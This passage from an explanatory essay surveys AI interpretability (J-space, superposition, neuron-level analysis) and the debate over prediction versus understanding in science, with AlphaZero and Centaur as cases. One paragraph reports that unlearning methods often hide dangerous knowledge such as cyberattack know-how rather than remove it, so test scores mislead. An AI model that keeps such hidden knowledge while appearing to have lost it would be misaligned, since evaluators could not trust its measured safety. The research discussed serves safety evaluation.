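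Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory's account of the brain, wrote a reply to the paper that covers parallels, limits and further tests. Their earlier experiments on people suggest how demanding a comparison could be. They flashed a word or number on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then showed a pattern that masked it. People said they had seen nothing, yet a hidden number could still speed up their response to the next one. When the word or number was just visible, brain activity suddenly spread to distant regions and lasted, an effect they call ignition.

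Researchers could look for the same thing in Claude by strengthening a concept in small steps and checking whether later layers respond gradually or with a jump. They could also look for information that affects an answer without entering the J-space, and check whether Claude is unable to report it. Even with a clear jump, Claude would still differ from the brain, which sustains its activity through feedback loops, whereas the model's "nine" and "seven" come from successive layers of a single forward pass.

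Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, action and speech. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. News coverage was less careful, as in Tahir's (2026) headline, *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*. The study is evidence for one marker on Mudrik's list, and it comes from a company examining its own product.

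### Neurons or patterns

The J-space and the persona vectors are both patterns across many numbers. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain represents things with such patterns or with specialised cells. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found a neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other faces. Interpretability researchers have had a similar debate. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* recounts that a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah proposed in 2020 that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions. A single neuron is one possible direction among many.

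Researchers preferred other units of analysis to single neurons mainly because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a direction in the space of neuron activations, and these directions overlap.

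Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way if their activations can be negative. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far apart as possible. To read a concept, a later neuron multiplies the pattern by that concept's direction and ignores negative results. If only A is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only A is detected. If A and B are present, the pattern is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still correct, though weaker. If all three are present, the pattern is (0, 0) and none of them can be detected. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together. However, the first neuron responds to all three concepts, and a researcher who watched only that neuron could not tell B from C.

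If networks work like this, researchers have to untangle the networks' activity first. They usually train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity as a longer list of features, then study those features.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the early studies, argued that this was mostly unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames the confusion in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones the concepts became coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had several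 neurons. Under superposition, unrelated concepts would be expected to share neurons instead.

According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. This explanation is better than "cats or cars" because it can be used to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. The neuron should respond to a V on some other object but not to a cat seen from behind.

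Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many of the apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were arbitrary, which supports Naomi Saphra's view that researchers need to know how a network developed.

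Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on judgments about how to treat weak activations and what counts as one thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University told the magazine that the hypothesis is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

Later work has answered part of that objection. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper and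 the Gospel's author is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results also make the choice between neurons and patterns less stark. The neurons' total contribution to the vector at a position is a sum of their activations (a), each multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weights (w):

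a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A pattern such as a persona vector can be partly broken down into these contributions from individual neurons, and the rest comes from attention. If researchers can interpret each contribution, they may be able to say what the pattern consists of. They would still have to explain why those neurons are active together, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

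### How much of a model anyone can explain

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because the two measure different things. Researchers could label most neurons and still understand very little about how millions of them work together to write a program or decide to deceive someone, just as a person could know nine words in ten on a page of legal text and be unable to follow the argument. Neither figure is a precise measurement, and Hilton's depends on what one counts as understanding.

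Google DeepMind's interpretability team had by then lowered its ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues said that over the previous year they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose specific problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely, and judge their progress by experiment. Cammarata's essay did not persuade Nanda to return to the earlier goal. He called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

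Early results are mixed on whether legible neurons help with practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. The neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

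The neurons were more useful for finding out what had happened inside a model. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that its test score has dropped. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The test score would be low either way, but hidden knowledge might come back.

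## Predicting behaviour without understanding it

A developer who sees a model fail a test of dangerous knowledge can predict its answers to similar questions without knowing why it gives them. Huckins makes a similar distinction about science as a whole in *The Prediction Revolution*. The publisher describes prediction as "knowledge of what" and understanding as "knowledge of how and why", and says the two advanced together for centuries but AI has now separated them.

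The difference can matter in practice. People who had watched Pomerleau's self-steering vehicle on ordinary roads could have predicted that it would stay on the next one, but not that it would have trouble at the bridge, unless they knew it steered by the grass beside the road.

### A large model and a tiny one

Huckins's July 2025 article is about scientists who use AI models to study the human mind. Two very different models of this kind appeared in *Nature* that month.

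Marcel Binz and colleagues made the larger one, Centaur, by training an existing language model with 70 billion weights on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Given a description of a task in ordinary language and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen better than established psychological models did, and it also worked on new versions of the tasks.

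Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, doubt that this accuracy reveals much about how people decide. The two Brown University researchers cite one critique that found Centaur's predictions often depart from what people do in well-known psychology experiments. Another critique found that Centaur sometimes predicts well without any information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. If a participant repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80 per cent of the time, even without information about the options, which a person would need to take part in the experiment.

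A shop that wanted to predict what its customers would buy next might not mind not knowing how a model makes its predictions. This is a serious problem for a psychologist, because a model could reach the same accuracy by capturing how people weigh rewards or how often they repeat their choices. Training on the experiments also made Centaur's internal activity match human brain scans more closely, but this is only a correlation.

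For the other *Nature* paper, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks that involve learning from rewards. These networks often beat the classical models and did as well as much larger networks.

With so few units, a researcher can draw everything the network does. A network with one unit carries a single number from one trial to the next, such as the strength of a rat's preference for the left lever. The researcher can plot how that number changes after each possible outcome and compare the plot with a theory. In a classical learning model, the change in the value (V) an animal gives to an option depends on the reward (r) and a learning rate (α):

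change in V = α(r − V)

If α is 0.2 and the reward is 1, V rises by 0.1 when it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.02 when it starts at 0.9. A plot of the change in V against its starting value is a straight line. If the same plot for a network trained on a real rat's behaviour is curved, the rat's learning departs from the theory, and the researcher can see where.

But a tiny network describes only one individual doing one simple task, whereas Centaur can attempt almost any experiment that can be put into words. Nobody has shown that a network of a few units could do the same, and more complicated behaviour will probably need larger networks, which are harder to understand.

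### The argument of the prize essay

Huckins's prize essay is about what follows if science can get many of its practical results from models like Centaur. Its argument, as Huckins presented it in the essay and in their interview with Stanford University, has roughly these steps:

1. Science has two aims, which are to produce useful technologies and treatments and to understand the universe.
2. For centuries, scientists did not have to choose between them, because pursuing one meant pursuing the other.
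3. Large datasets and AI now make practical advances possible without a matching gain in understanding.
4. Understanding is therefore no longer a key step towards many practical benefits, and practical benefits are what scientists often have to emphasise in grant applications.
5. Understanding may lose priority as a result, so "we have the responsibility to decide which matters most".

The third step has the best evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Huckins says no one understands how it works, yet researchers have used it to design small proteins that could improve cancer treatment. The book's description also mentions AI tools that help paralysed people speak again.

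The second step is too strong. As Serre and Pavlick note, Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted the movements of the planets from a false theory of the heavens. Medicine has many similar cases. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked it out in the 1970s. Huckins can reply that these were isolated successes, and that scientists now have a general method for producing more of them. This reply claims only that such cases have become more common, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

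Huckins's main objection to science settling for prediction is that it would leave curiosity unsatisfied. Many scientists, Huckins says, would still want to know how and why the world works even if science had no practical benefits. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who trained in visual neuroscience, has raised the bleaker possibility that science without the goal of understanding is "inherently nihilistic", a question included in the announcement of Chirimuuta's lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Philosophy in Retrospect and Prospect*. Neither point will persuade a funder who cares only about cures, but the example of the bridge might, because a treatment that works for unknown reasons can fail just as inexplicably when doctors give it to a new group of patients.

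Huckins thinks AI can help scientific understanding as well as hinder it. Testing a hypothesis about protein folding once required laborious laboratory work, but researchers can now use AlphaFold's predictions as data. Some laboratory work is still necessary, because a hypothesis that fits the predictions may be describing AlphaFold's errors. Huckins worries that understanding has become optional, since the useful predictions come first and scientists can go on to study them "if they so desire".

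### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Wanting to understand may not be enough, according to the November 2026 extract from the book. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America quotes Krenn as calling this the "dystopia of future science". Krenn finds it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn is not fatalistic, and thinks tools, possibly using AI themselves, could help break such solutions into manageable pieces.

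Some results already look like this. An AI model has found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and nobody understands why it works, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, considers what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". The detector design seems to be one that people don't understand, rather than one they can't. Physicists know the laws that govern light and mirrors, and they can simulate the design with a part missing to see what that part contributes. They lack a short explanation of why the arrangement works so well. More study might provide one, whereas Krenn's dystopia would require solutions that people couldn't understand however long they studied them.

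A network may also contain no law to extract. Serre and Pavlick describe models that other researchers trained on orbits simulated with Newton's mechanics. The models predicted the orbits very accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. The researchers knew which laws to look for. In a part of physics that nobody has explained, they would find it much harder to tell a new law from a system like Ptolemy's, which made good predictions but was wrong about how the planets move.

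### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, now works on teaching people some of what a network has learned. The extract describes an experiment with AlphaZero, the company's chess program. The program learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player, so it may use ideas that chess players have never had.

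Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a paper that Kim co-wrote, treat a concept as a direction in the network's activation space, much like a persona vector. Nobody can label examples of an unknown idea, however, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a vector v that satisfied this condition at each step:

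v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activity pattern for a position in the continuation AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ is the pattern for a position in a worse continuation. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero numbers, to keep out irrelevant information. They also used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.

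Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching, because they represented something familiar or applied to a single position. The researchers therefore checked whether each concept could help another program. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version on positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

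To check that the remaining concepts were new, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between people. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, but in one late layer the activity patterns from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept from a limited number of directions, taken either from AlphaZero's games or from the human ones. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. Even these may not be new to everyone, since a player can know an idea that does not come up in a sample of games.

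Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below that range. Each began by solving puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

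| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one did so by only a single puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the student program. Some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the last round, or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. But the players may have learned more than their scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose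 a different one.

Those comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores, which only measure how well a player predicts AlphaZero. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen for it. Black has gained a pawn move, but that move exposes Black's king, and in one continuation White can give up the queen and still come out ahead. After studying AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6" (the pawn move) and explained how the pawn would help White to attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

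Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's move at the start but missed it at the end. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb that AlphaZero never learned, such as getting the king to safety early. A few examples may not be enough to change habits that have worked well for a grandmaster for decades.

Huckins writes in the extract that it is hard to tell how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas, and doubts that the method will carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win with an idea they cannot put into words, but scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they could not fully explain to colleagues. Kim accepts that success is not guaranteed. She told Huckins that she feels some urgency because she has young children, and she hopes they will be able to become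 experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

### Does better prediction have to cost understanding?

Chirimuuta has argued that models in computational neuroscience are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". An older method for estimating arm movements from brain activity uses a simple equation that researchers can understand at a glance, even though some of its assumptions are false. A neural network can also estimate these movements, but nobody can understand its equations that way.

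The philosophers Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the thing it models. They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a model they only half understand may help them more than a simple one they understand completely. Crook and Kästner hold that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to change it.

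Their example has two people, Bob and Alice, trying to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob adds up two of them and understands his model perfectly. Alice has a model with all five, but she ignores the last and sometimes mixes up the multipliers. Suppose that the factors are 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1, and that the true formula is:

y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

The correct answer is 5. Bob gets 3, while Alice gets 4.8 even if she swaps the first two multipliers. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the phenomenon better.

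The example shows that a partial grasp of a complicated model can be useful, but Alice starts with a short formula and knows what each term stands for, which researchers lack when they look inside a neural network. The example also tests only her predictions. Someone who accepts Huckins's contrast would want to know whether Alice could explain why the third factor matters, or what would happen if it changed. Crook and Kästner include such abilities in their definition, and they say that whether complex models will deepen understanding is an empirical question.

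Their argument also mostly doesn't address Huckins's main worry. Huckins agrees that scientists can learn from AlphaFold's predictions, but the prize essay is about whether they will still have a reason to once they have the predictions and the practical benefits. Such a trade-off between prediction and understanding would come from how people fund and reward science, and could exist even if people could understand every model.

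In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Ellie Pavlick raised a concern about using AI to explain the brain: "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Researchers who model the brain with a system they don't understand still have to explain both the brain and the model.

This is right about a model that researchers use only to imitate the brain, but they can sometimes learn from a model without reading its weights. Crook and Kästner describe a study of working memory in which researchers trained two kinds of network to remember items during a delay. In one kind, connections could briefly change strength, as some connections in the brain do. Both kinds withstood distractions, but the networks with changeable connections coped better when they lost some connections, and their activity was more like that of the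 primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers had built in this difference themselves, so they could learn its effects even though much of each network remained unexplained. They could not learn this way about anything they had not thought to vary.

To understand the behaviour, researchers would have to look inside the model, as Pavlick recommends. A theory of how an AI system does something could then serve as a candidate theory of how people do it. Serre and Pavlick give an example based on steering. When a language model has just read the word "good", adding one vector makes it produce "bad", and adding another makes it produce the Spanish "bueno". The same vectors work in other contexts, so the model seems to represent a relation such as "opposite of" as a consistent direction. Human brains might do the same, and neuroscientists could check by looking for such directions in brain scans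 or electrode recordings. Pavlick thinks it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what people do, but also unlikely that the two have nothing in common.
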